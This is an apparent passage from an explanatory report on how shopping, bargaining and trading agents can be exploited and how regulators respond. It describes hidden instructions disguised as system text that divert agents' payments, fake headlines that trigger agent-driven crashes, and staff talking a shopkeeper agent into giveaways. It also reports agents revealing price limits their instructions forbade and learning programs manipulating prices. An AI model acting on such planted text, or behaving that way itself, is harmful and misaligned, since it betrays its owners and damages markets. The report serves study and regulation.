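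The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o, in 113,472 trials. At equal prices, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six kinds of wording, but the value of those wordings ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A seller who looked only at how often each wording won would miss this difference. If a pair of headphones costs the seller $80, a 10% premium that raises the price from $100 to $110 without losing sales increases the profit by half.

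Some of these sentences give the agent a reason to pay more, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", which may be evidence of quality. But one of the largest premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. The two sentences state the same fact, so a seller could exploit this weakness without lying.

Rivals can copy a successful sentence, though. Buecheler and colleagues cite research on search assistants in which sellers planted text to promote their own products and discredit others. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often.

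### Why does it matter that shoppers share a model?

A bias is worth more to a seller when many customers' agents share it, because shared biases, like correlated errors in trading, don't cancel out. If 600 customers' agents all run on GPT-4.1, the rewritten mousepad description would bring in about 131 extra sales. A bias that affects only one customer's agent is worth almost nothing, because few sellers would rewrite a listing for one person.

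When customers' agents share a model, a seller with access to it can also test a new product description before using it. In an afternoon, the seller can have the model choose a mousepad 200 times with the old description and 200 times with the new one, which nobody could ask 600 human customers to do.

Different models agree on many purchases. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, asked frontier models to recommend products in 161 categories. In 28 of them, one product was the dominant first choice of every model. This doesn't prove the models are biased, since the product may simply be the best. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models disagreed on coding tools, with each favouring their own company's product (Claude Code and Codex, respectively).

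All three models in the mock shop favoured products with endorsements and high ratings, so a seller can count on a better rating to help with any of them. The best position on the page, however, depends on which model is shopping. Allouah and colleagues also found that a model update can drastically change products' market shares, so a carefully tuned listing may suddenly stop working.

Companies can use agents to bargain with suppliers that are too small to justify a person's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that using agents this way multiplies their systematic errors as well as their gains. A supplier that finds such an error could use it against every company that runs the same agent.

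### Getting the first offer in

Speed can matter more than wording. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) created a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents bought meals or building services from other agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers could search among 300 businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The researchers estimated that being first usually gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business could therefore gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

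A person typing replies would struggle to use this opportunity, because a rival's software can answer instantly. A restaurant owner could run a fast agent instead, but once every restaurant did so, only the fastest would benefit.

Taking the first good offer is also sensible when the next one is unlikely to be better. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Taking the first good offer probably harms customers more when the search is poor. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

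Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals. Others included text disguised as system instructions, which told customers' agents to buy from that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

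### An AI shopkeeper

Customers can exploit a selling agent just by talking to it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

The staff soon found that the agent gave in to requests. They talked it into many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss, which caused the shop's steepest fall in value. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them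 again within days.

The agent also missed easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. For the second phase, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counted the required research among the most useful changes.

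Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was poor at catching the shopkeeper's mistakes.

Some staff then tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have been a clear case of arbitrage. One employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. The agent ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, the reporters also found ways to get things for free.

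These customers had months to experiment and were having fun, and a real shop could refuse to serve them. The sums were also tiny. But the method required no technical skill, and it worked on an agent whose owner wanted it to make money.

### How well do agents bargain?

People could take advantage of AI sellers that reveal their lowest acceptable price. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini often did so early in the negotiation, although their instructions forbade it. Their limit was $225,000, while people negotiating the same sale typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. A buyer who learned the seller's limit could hold out for nearly $5,000 less than people usually paid. These were small models, and larger ones may be less likely to reveal their limit.

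Agents also make poor use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their counterparts valued. The agents understood this information and often responded to it, but didn't reliably get better deals, because they failed to ask for enough of what they valued in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise found that agents don't exploit private information as game theory predicts.

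This suggests that a person could do well by opening with an ambitious offer and conceding slowly. The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* faced other agents, though, so the study doesn't show how well this would work for a human. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* offers some support, because its language models made cautious proposals and accepted most of the offers they received. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), people bargained harder, but other people rejected their offers more often. A person who bargains hard with a language model might get the better terms without the rejections.

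### When the other side has a better agent

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each person described what they wanted in a short interview, and the agents then haggled without further help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

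The company also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were roughly 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

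Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of this $5.55 gap may arise because the two groups bought different things. When Anthropic compared the same items, a buyer lost only $2.45 by having Haiku.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. An owner who can't see the loss has no reason to replace the agent, so this kind of opportunity could last. The robot in Oslo kept losing money for a similar reason.

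Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices or its chance of a sale. Anyone hoping to profit from weaker agents would therefore do better to pay for a stronger model than to write tougher instructions. No person bargained directly with an agent in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a skilled human would have beaten Haiku or Opus.

### Where agents do better than people

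Many people would be better off letting an agent bargain for them. In an experiment with more than 200 people, Zhu and colleagues found that participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but got better results when the AI negotiated for them (*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 2026). A person who insists on bargaining against an agent may therefore be at a disadvantage.

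Agents are also less vulnerable than people to some familiar sales tactics. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on real customers. The agents looked at more products than people did and were less deterred by a product's low place in the list. A seller who pays for a high position may get less for the money when the customer is an agent.

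AI agents can exploit people too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which an AI assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored e-books. The assistant succeeded substantially more often than ordinary placement in search results. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less. The experiments show a clear benefit to the seller, but it is less clear that the AI harmed customers.

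### Can better models and instructions close the gaps?

Newer models have fixed some of these weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the fake reviews and hidden instructions in the Microsoft market, but in some tests it still took the first offer every time. A later poster from the mock-shop project, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A product's position still matters, endorsements help, "sponsored" labels hurt, and rewritten descriptions can win significant market share. Those models are about a year old, so the latest ones may do better.

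Wadi and Ma found that an item's place in the list affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. But more reasoning costs more money, and a company that serves millions of shoppers may not want to pay for much of it when the purchase is as small as toothpaste.

Instructions work for some biases and not others. In the mock shop, telling agents to ignore position and focus on price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but some position bias remained. In bargaining, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) substantially improved models' results by giving them feedback on how much each deal was worth to them and training them on examples of what people prefer. By contrast, when Cosentino and colleagues made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession,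 individual offers looked more strategic but the final deals were no more efficient.

An agent's maker can also work around a bias without changing the model. The agent's software could shuffle the products before passing them to the model, so no seller gains by paying for the best spot. It could also hold back early offers until several have arrived. The agent would still favour whatever came first, but sellers could no longer arrange to be first. Neither fix would stop a seller from testing descriptions on a copy of the model, because the agent has to read the description to identify what it is buying.

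## Do these openings make markets steadier or more fragile?

A person who profits from agents' mistakes can make those mistakes smaller or larger. If many agents have pushed a share's price too low, someone who buys it helps the price recover, which closes the opening. Someone who posts fake news to make the agents sell pushes the price further from what the share is worth.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that profitable speculation steadies prices. *Noise Trader Risk* (1990) quotes his reasoning that speculators can generally destabilise a market only by buying high and selling low, which loses them money.

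The Oslo traders show how Friedman's argument can fail. They bought low and sold high, yet pushed the price away from its proper level in between. The argument works when moving a price takes a lot of buying at bad prices, but a few tiny purchases were enough to move the robot's price.

### Why arbitrageurs may retreat when prices are most wrong

Correcting a price takes money and time. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and is usually risky, unlike textbook arbitrage, which needs no capital and carries no risk. A fairly small number of specialists do most real arbitrage, using other people's money. Arbitrage can therefore stop working in extreme conditions, when prices are far from what assets are worth.

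Suppose a fund has $1 million from investors and borrows $3 million. It buys 40,000 shares at $100 each, knowing they are worth $120. Its lender lets it hold shares worth at most four times its own money.

If the price falls to $90, the shares are worth $3.6 million and the fund has only $600,000 of its own money left. It is now allowed to hold only $2.4 million of shares, so it has to sell a third of them. The gap between price and value has grown from $20 to $30, which makes the trade more attractive, but the fund is selling. Its sales may also push the price down further and force similar funds to sell.

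If the price then rises to $120, the fund makes $400,000. It would have made $800,000 if it had been able to keep all its shares.

Investors can cause the same problem even when a fund hasn't borrowed. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* summarises Shleifer and Vishny's argument that investors may take a bad month as a sign that the manager is incompetent and withdraw their money. The paper estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. Rules that stop investors from withdrawing for a time reduce the problem but don't remove it.

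### August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007 to quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Many of them bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful funds had record losses.

The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) uses a simple test strategy to work out what happened. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It makes money when short-lived price movements reverse, much like someone trading against a herd.

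| Date in August 2007 | Test strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, although its returns in 2006 had typically varied by only about half a percentage point a day. A fund with four times that exposure would have lost about 27%. The wider market rose on the first two days.

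Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and some of those funds cut their positions too. When the selling stopped, prices recovered. Funds that had sold to limit their losses missed part of the rebound.

Crowding had made the funds more fragile. The test strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. As competition reduced the profit on each trade, funds borrowed more to keep up the returns their investors expected, which left them less able to survive a few bad days.

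In a second paper, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo used data on individual trades to trace the start of the selling. They found a short wave on 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

They also simulated a simple market maker that held each position for five minutes. It had made money on average on every day of the previous two weeks, but it lost money on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. Khandani and Lo suspect that fast-trading hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading, responded to the early losses by trading less on the 8th. This would have removed buyers just as other funds needed them. By the close on 13 August, all five model portfolios in the study were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th.

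Market makers who could hold their positions for longer earned more that week. But the timing was difficult, since someone who started the test strategy after the first day's loss would have lost another 5.7% before gaining 5.9% on the Friday.

Khandani and Lo repeatedly warn that their evidence is indirect and their conclusions tentative. They can't say who sold first or why. Several managers may each have decided to reduce their borrowing without realising how many others held the same shares.

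### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The funds in 2007 got into trouble because they held similar investments. In 2010, a single program overwhelmed the traders who normally absorb large sales.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two American regulators. At 2:32 p.m. on an already volatile day, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These were the same futures that Sarao traded. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

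The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The price fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 alone, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The article also describes fast traders buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves. This raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and a program that sells in proportion to volume would then sell faster.

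By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts to see why the fast traders hadn't stopped the fall. The 16 most active intermediaries, which the researchers call High Frequency Traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. The High Frequency Traders had always kept their positions small, and they didn't suddenly change how they traded when the price fell. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier.

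Other traders bought more of the contracts. Many of them were probably trying to profit from the gap between futures and share prices by buying the cheaper futures and selling the corresponding shares. This closed the gap but spread the fall to the stock market, where many small investors had standing instructions to sell if a price dropped too far, and few buyers were left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Someone who bought at one of the low prices might not have kept the profit, because exchanges later cancelled some trades.

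The CFTC accused Sarao of placing fake sell orders on the day of the crash, but the official account quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues focuses on the large selling program. Although that program was neither intelligent nor part of a herd, the crash shows that prices can fall sharply when sell orders arrive faster than others are able or willing to buy. Many similar agents could produce a similar rush of selling.

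### How many agents does it take?

Ross and colleagues found that false commentary could lead language-model traders to misprice an asset. Wang and Saxena later estimated how many agents would have to share a reaction for it to cause a crash.

They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded in 108 situations, asking each model three times. The fake headline described earlier, which made all three sell everything, reported a regulator's investigation into the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Without a headline, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought and Luna did nothing.

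The models could recognise a famous hoax without being good at judging new ones. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when given the original text, and often identified the hoax in its answer. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

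Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular trading agent takes in practice. Value traders bought whenever the price was too low, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. The price therefore settles roughly where

shares sold per second = 80 × (100 − price).

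If a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. If 400 agents sell the same number of shares within four minutes, or 500 a second, the price should fall by more than $6. It actually fell by about 9.6% after the fake headline, presumably because each agent sold all its shares at once and the simulation makes volatile prices more sensitive to trades.

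The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% below the share's value as a flash crash. After the headline, a group of 100 DeepSeek agents crashed the market only 2% of the time, but 150 agents did so 30% of the time and 200 did so 92% of the time. With 300 or more agents, every run had a crash, whichever of the three models was used.

This can happen without anyone deceiving the agents. When an ordinary selling program pushed the price down, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the small fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs. In a larger crash modelled on the one in 2010, 400 of them deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents didn't deepen either fall, because they didn't react to prices alone.

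These numbers apply to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That number equals about 1% of the accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported opening for trading agents by September 2026. To cause such a crash, the agents would all have to own the same share and react in the same way.

Variety among the agents did less to prevent crashes than might be expected. With 200 agents, a mixture of the three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving the agents five different investor personalities reduced this to 4%, but 400 such agents crashed the market in every run. Varying when the agents made decisions helped more. With intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

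In the simulation, someone can profit from the agents by betting against the share and then posting the fake headline, which causes the crash. Value traders can also profit, at the expense of the agents' owners, by buying during the crash, which brings the price back up. Doubling the value traders' buying prevented every crash with 200 agents, but 400 agents still caused one every time.

This probably overstates how easily prices correct, because the value traders keep buying at the same rate however far the price falls, whereas the funds in 2007 and the fast traders in 2010 had limits.

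### Which controls stopped the crashes?

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the language model. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The second caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The third filters out any headline that a second source hasn't confirmed. They also tested a simplified version of the trading pause that US exchanges use for shares in large companies.

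The table shows how far the price fell below $100 on average, with 400 DeepSeek agents unless stated otherwise.

| Control | Fake headline | Ordinary selling program | Crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
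| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls outside the model | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough that the average fell too. In 2010, a different kind of pause worked within seconds.

Checking for a second source helped only against false news, and it could fail if another outlet repeated the story. When the check missed half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The order freeze worked in all three cases, but it sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily, about 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and about 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

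The most dangerous safeguard was an automatic sale after a 3% loss. With this rule, 400 of 450 shocks led to price falls of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limit. A rule that sensibly protects one investor can ruin many investors if they all use it. The loss limit in the table avoided this by making agents stop trading instead of selling.

Faster agents didn't help either. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash modelled on 2010 deepened to 35.9%.

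Market rules already require conventional trading firms to have limits and emergency stops of this kind. None of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

### Bubbles among AI traders

Agents can also push prices too high, even when nobody misleads them. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 20 copies of a language model trade a share that paid an average of 0.7 units per period. Cash earned 5% interest, and the agents could exchange each share for 14 units at the end. The share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units throughout, and the agents' instructions included this value.

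Some models still produced large bubbles. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, the price was typically more than 10 units away from the asset's value of 14. It was only about 0.2 away with the newer Llama 3.3 70B and almost exactly right with DeepSeek V3. These differences between models may help explain why other experiments have found that language models keep prices close to an asset's value. All 14 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence of how much models vary than of how today's models behave.

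Mixing two models didn't reliably reduce bubbles. Adding DeepSeek V3 to a market of GPT-4o mini agents reduced the bubble, but in some other pairs, the more sensible model followed the bubble-prone one into a bubble.

On average, the agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they traded on those forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. But their notes suggest that many also knew the share was overpriced. When prices were above 14, they wrote more often about buying to resell at a higher price. Another AI model scored these notes, so this finding is less certain than the price data. If it is right, an agent that recognises a mispricing may still add to it because it expects the bubble to grow.

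The rules also limited how much agents could correct the price. Agents couldn't borrow money or sell shares they didn't own. An agent that identified the share as overpriced could sell the shares it held, but after that it couldn't push the price down any further.

Ouyang and Sui also changed the agents' instructions. The paper doesn't give a unit for the results, but they appear to be average prices: 17.0 with the standard instructions, 22.3 when the agents were told to follow trends, and 15.4 when they were told to rely less on trends and more on the share's value. Someone who can change the instructions of many agents at once could therefore steady a market or destabilise it.

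Encouraging agents to fear losses lowered the average price to 14.1, closer to the true value than it was under any instruction meant to reduce a bias. The fear of losses may have offset another bias, though an average can also hide prices that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### What officials have seen and what they fear

Official warnings go further than anything observed in markets. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. But the Bank's 2024 survey and AFM's 2026 study, both described earlier, suggest that fully autonomous AI was still uncommon in finance.

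Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised the same concern in June 2026, when they sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents might herd. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no emergency stop for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures. The survey is evidence of poor preparation, but it doesn't show that AI has caused a crash, and it covers far more than trading.

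The events of August 2007 and the flash crash came long before today's language models. The tariff rumour of April 2025 is a closer match, but AFM's account doesn't show how much of the S&P 500's swing came from trading models, or whether those models were similar, so we can't attribute the swing to a shared AI mistake.

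## Where does the law draw the line, and what could regulators change?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on profiting from a bot's predictable behaviour. Whether it is legal depends on how someone does it. The main legal tests have different criteria, so a trade can pass one and fail another.

### What the tests look for

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), defines manipulation in financial markets. A trade, an order or "any other behaviour" is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, an artificial price. This part of the article doesn't mention intent.

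Traders have a defence if they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. The second condition would have been a problem for the two Oslo traders. They were acquitted under an older law, partly because of evidence that other traders tolerated such behaviour.

Spreading false information about a share is manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. Someone who bets against a share, publishes a negative post about it and profits from the fall must disclose the bet in the post, even if the opinion is sincere. The same rules would apply if the readers were trading agents.

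The American ban on spoofing is narrower and depends on the trader's state of mind. In futures and similar markets, traders may not place orders they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. According to guidance from the CFTC (2013), recklessness is not enough to violate the ban, and cancelling an order in good faith is lawful. But a single order can break the law, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the trader meant to manipulate the price.

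Courts can infer this intent from a program's settings. The trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. An appeal court upheld his three-year prison sentence, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017). LexBlog explains that the program cancelled the large orders as soon as a set time passed, the small orders went through, or anyone accepted one of the large orders. The last setting is especially strong evidence of intent, because someone who wants to buy doesn't withdraw when a seller appears.

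Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* notes that the ruling lets traders plan to cancel an order under certain conditions if they designed it to go through under others. For example, a market maker cancels an offer when the market moves, but is willing to trade if someone accepts it first.

Wire fraud, another American offence, requires a lie that matters. The Peraire-Bueno brothers' false data didn't meet this test because, as Chowdhary reports, it had no effect on the relay. That reasoning suggests a lie could count if a bot acts on it, even if no person sees it.

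Whether trading against a bot is legal can also depend on how the trader learned about it. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, explain that American insider-trading law requires a breach of duty to the source of the information. Someone who works out a bot's habits from public prices owes the bot's owner no such duty, but an employee who sells the bot's code probably does. In April 2026, prosecutors brought the first criminal insider-trading case involving a prediction market, alleging that an Army master sergeant had bet using classified information.

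### Which ways of beating a bot are illegal?

The table applies three of these tests to the kinds of conduct described in earlier sections, for shares and futures contracts covered by the relevant law. Its answers are interpretations of the rules, not court decisions, and conduct marked "no" may still break other laws.

| Conduct | EU: manipulation? | US: spoofing? | US: wire fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
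| Seeing from public prices that a fund's program will keep buying, and buying first | Probably not | No | No |
| Selling after a false rumour has raised the price, without having spread it | Probably not | No | No |
| Making small purchases to raise a robot's price, then selling to it | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Displaying large orders and cancelling them as planned | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
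| Buying heavily in the last seconds to decide a bet | Probably | No | Hard to prove |
| Posting false news so that agents sell | Yes | No | Probably |
| Planting an instruction that makes an agent hand over its money | Only if it affects a price | No | Probably |

The third row is the hardest because the trader really buys the shares and makes no false statement, yet buys them only to create a price that wouldn't otherwise exist. The EU's test concerns that price, while the spoofing ban concerns whether the trader meant to cancel an order.

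The spoofing ban doesn't cover the last-second purchases either, but the same American statute has another rule for the period when an exchange sets its closing or settlement price. Traders break that rule if they intentionally or recklessly disregard orderly trading during that period. The CFTC says a large effect on the settlement price doesn't break the rule by itself.

None of these financial rules covers a seller who rewrites a product description to attract shopping agents, and a true description isn't fraud just because it makes an agent overpay. Hidden text instructing an agent to buy is harder to classify, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Disguising it as a message from the agent's owner would come closer to fraud.

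### What if nobody intended it?

A learning program may have no settings like Coscia's for a court to examine. Suppose it has shares to sell. In its table, the estimated earnings are $8 for a simple sale and $11 for placing a large buy order first, selling as the price rises and then cancelling the order. The program will usually choose the second sequence, even though nobody wrote a rule to deceive anyone and the table records only what has worked.

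If the owner sees the pattern and lets it continue, prosecutors could argue that the owner now intends it. An owner who never checks may be reckless at most, which isn't enough under the CFTC's guidance, so the rule gives owners a reason not to check.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about collusion. Regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent because they assumed people would struggle to keep prices away from the competitive level without talking to each other. In his team's simulations, learning programs kept prices away from that level without communicating.

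A newer version of these programs, which can plan ahead, also learned to manipulate prices together. When an asset's value rose, they bought enough to push the price above that value, then sold as it came back down. They did this without sending each other messages or placing fake orders and cancelling them. For example, if the value rose from $100 to $104, the programs might push the price to $107 and sell near the top to traders who follow rising prices.

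Goldstein considers these results quite credible evidence about real markets because, unlike people, the programs can't react to being in an experiment. But they could still behave differently in a real market, where rivals and conditions keep changing.

His argument is also stronger for some laws than for others. The EU's main manipulation test depends on the signal or price that a trade creates, so it could cover the programs that pushed the price to $107. AFM insists that firms remain responsible for what their self-learning models do. It wants them to prove that safeguards still work after each retraining, and to keep records of model versions, changes to the model's goal and human interventions.

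American law could also rely less on intent. The CFTC treats buying above the lowest available offer as an offence whatever the trader intended, and it requires only recklessness for violations during the closing period. Extending the recklessness standard to spoofing would cover an AI agent's owner who ignored clear warnings from a test. But it could worry honest traders, some of whom told the CFTC that they order more than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest.

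A rule against high prices or cautious trading would be harder to write. Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate that price. The rule might also punish programs that are too cautious only because of early bad luck, like those in the simulations of "artificial stupidity".

### California's and New York's pricing laws

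US states have started with the narrower problem of competitors using the same pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bars companies from using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends.

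The law also makes it easier to bring a case under California's competition law. A complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to contain facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This matters when prices move together, because shops can produce that pattern by reacting separately to the same costs. But more companies that acted independently may have to pay for a legal defence.

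AB 325 doesn't cover much of what earlier sections described. Two shops with separate learning bots may keep prices high without sharing software, agreeing on anything or coercing anyone. A seller can also use its own prices to steer a rival's bot without any agreement. If two shops ask the same language model to set prices from competitors' data, they might be using a common pricing algorithm, but using one doesn't by itself break the law.

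Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines several landlords' data to coordinate rents. The ban applies even if the landlords have no separate agreement. In its case over Amazon's Project Nessie, the FTC relies on a federal ban on unfair methods of competition, which also applies without an agreement between rivals.

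### Making prices harder to exploit

Regulators and exchanges can also make exploiting bots less profitable by changing how a market works. The clearest evidence comes from Polymarket, where suspicious trading at the end of five-minute Bitcoin bets disappeared after the exchange began using a 60-second average price. But averaging reduces the effect of genuine price moves as well as deliberate pushes. A rise in the last ten seconds counts for only a sixth as much, so the bet no longer reflects the final price.

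Macey and Enriques propose that exchanges and the CFTC reject contracts whose outcome a trader can materially influence. They compare these contracts to insurance on a stranger's life, which the law forbids in advance because it gives the policyholder a reason to want the stranger dead. Five-minute Bitcoin bets seem to be the kind of contract they would reject. Checking every contract would take a lot of work, since CFTC-regulated exchanges listed more than 8,000 in May 2026, compared with about 220 in all of 2021.

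Batch auctions reduce the advantage of speed. Suppose news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.20 while a market maker is still offering to sell at $10.01. In an ordinary market, the fastest bot buys at $10.01 and gains 19 cents. If the exchange collects orders for one second and matches them all at a single price, the market maker has time to withdraw the offer. If the offer remains, the bots bid against each other, which pushes the price towards $10.20.

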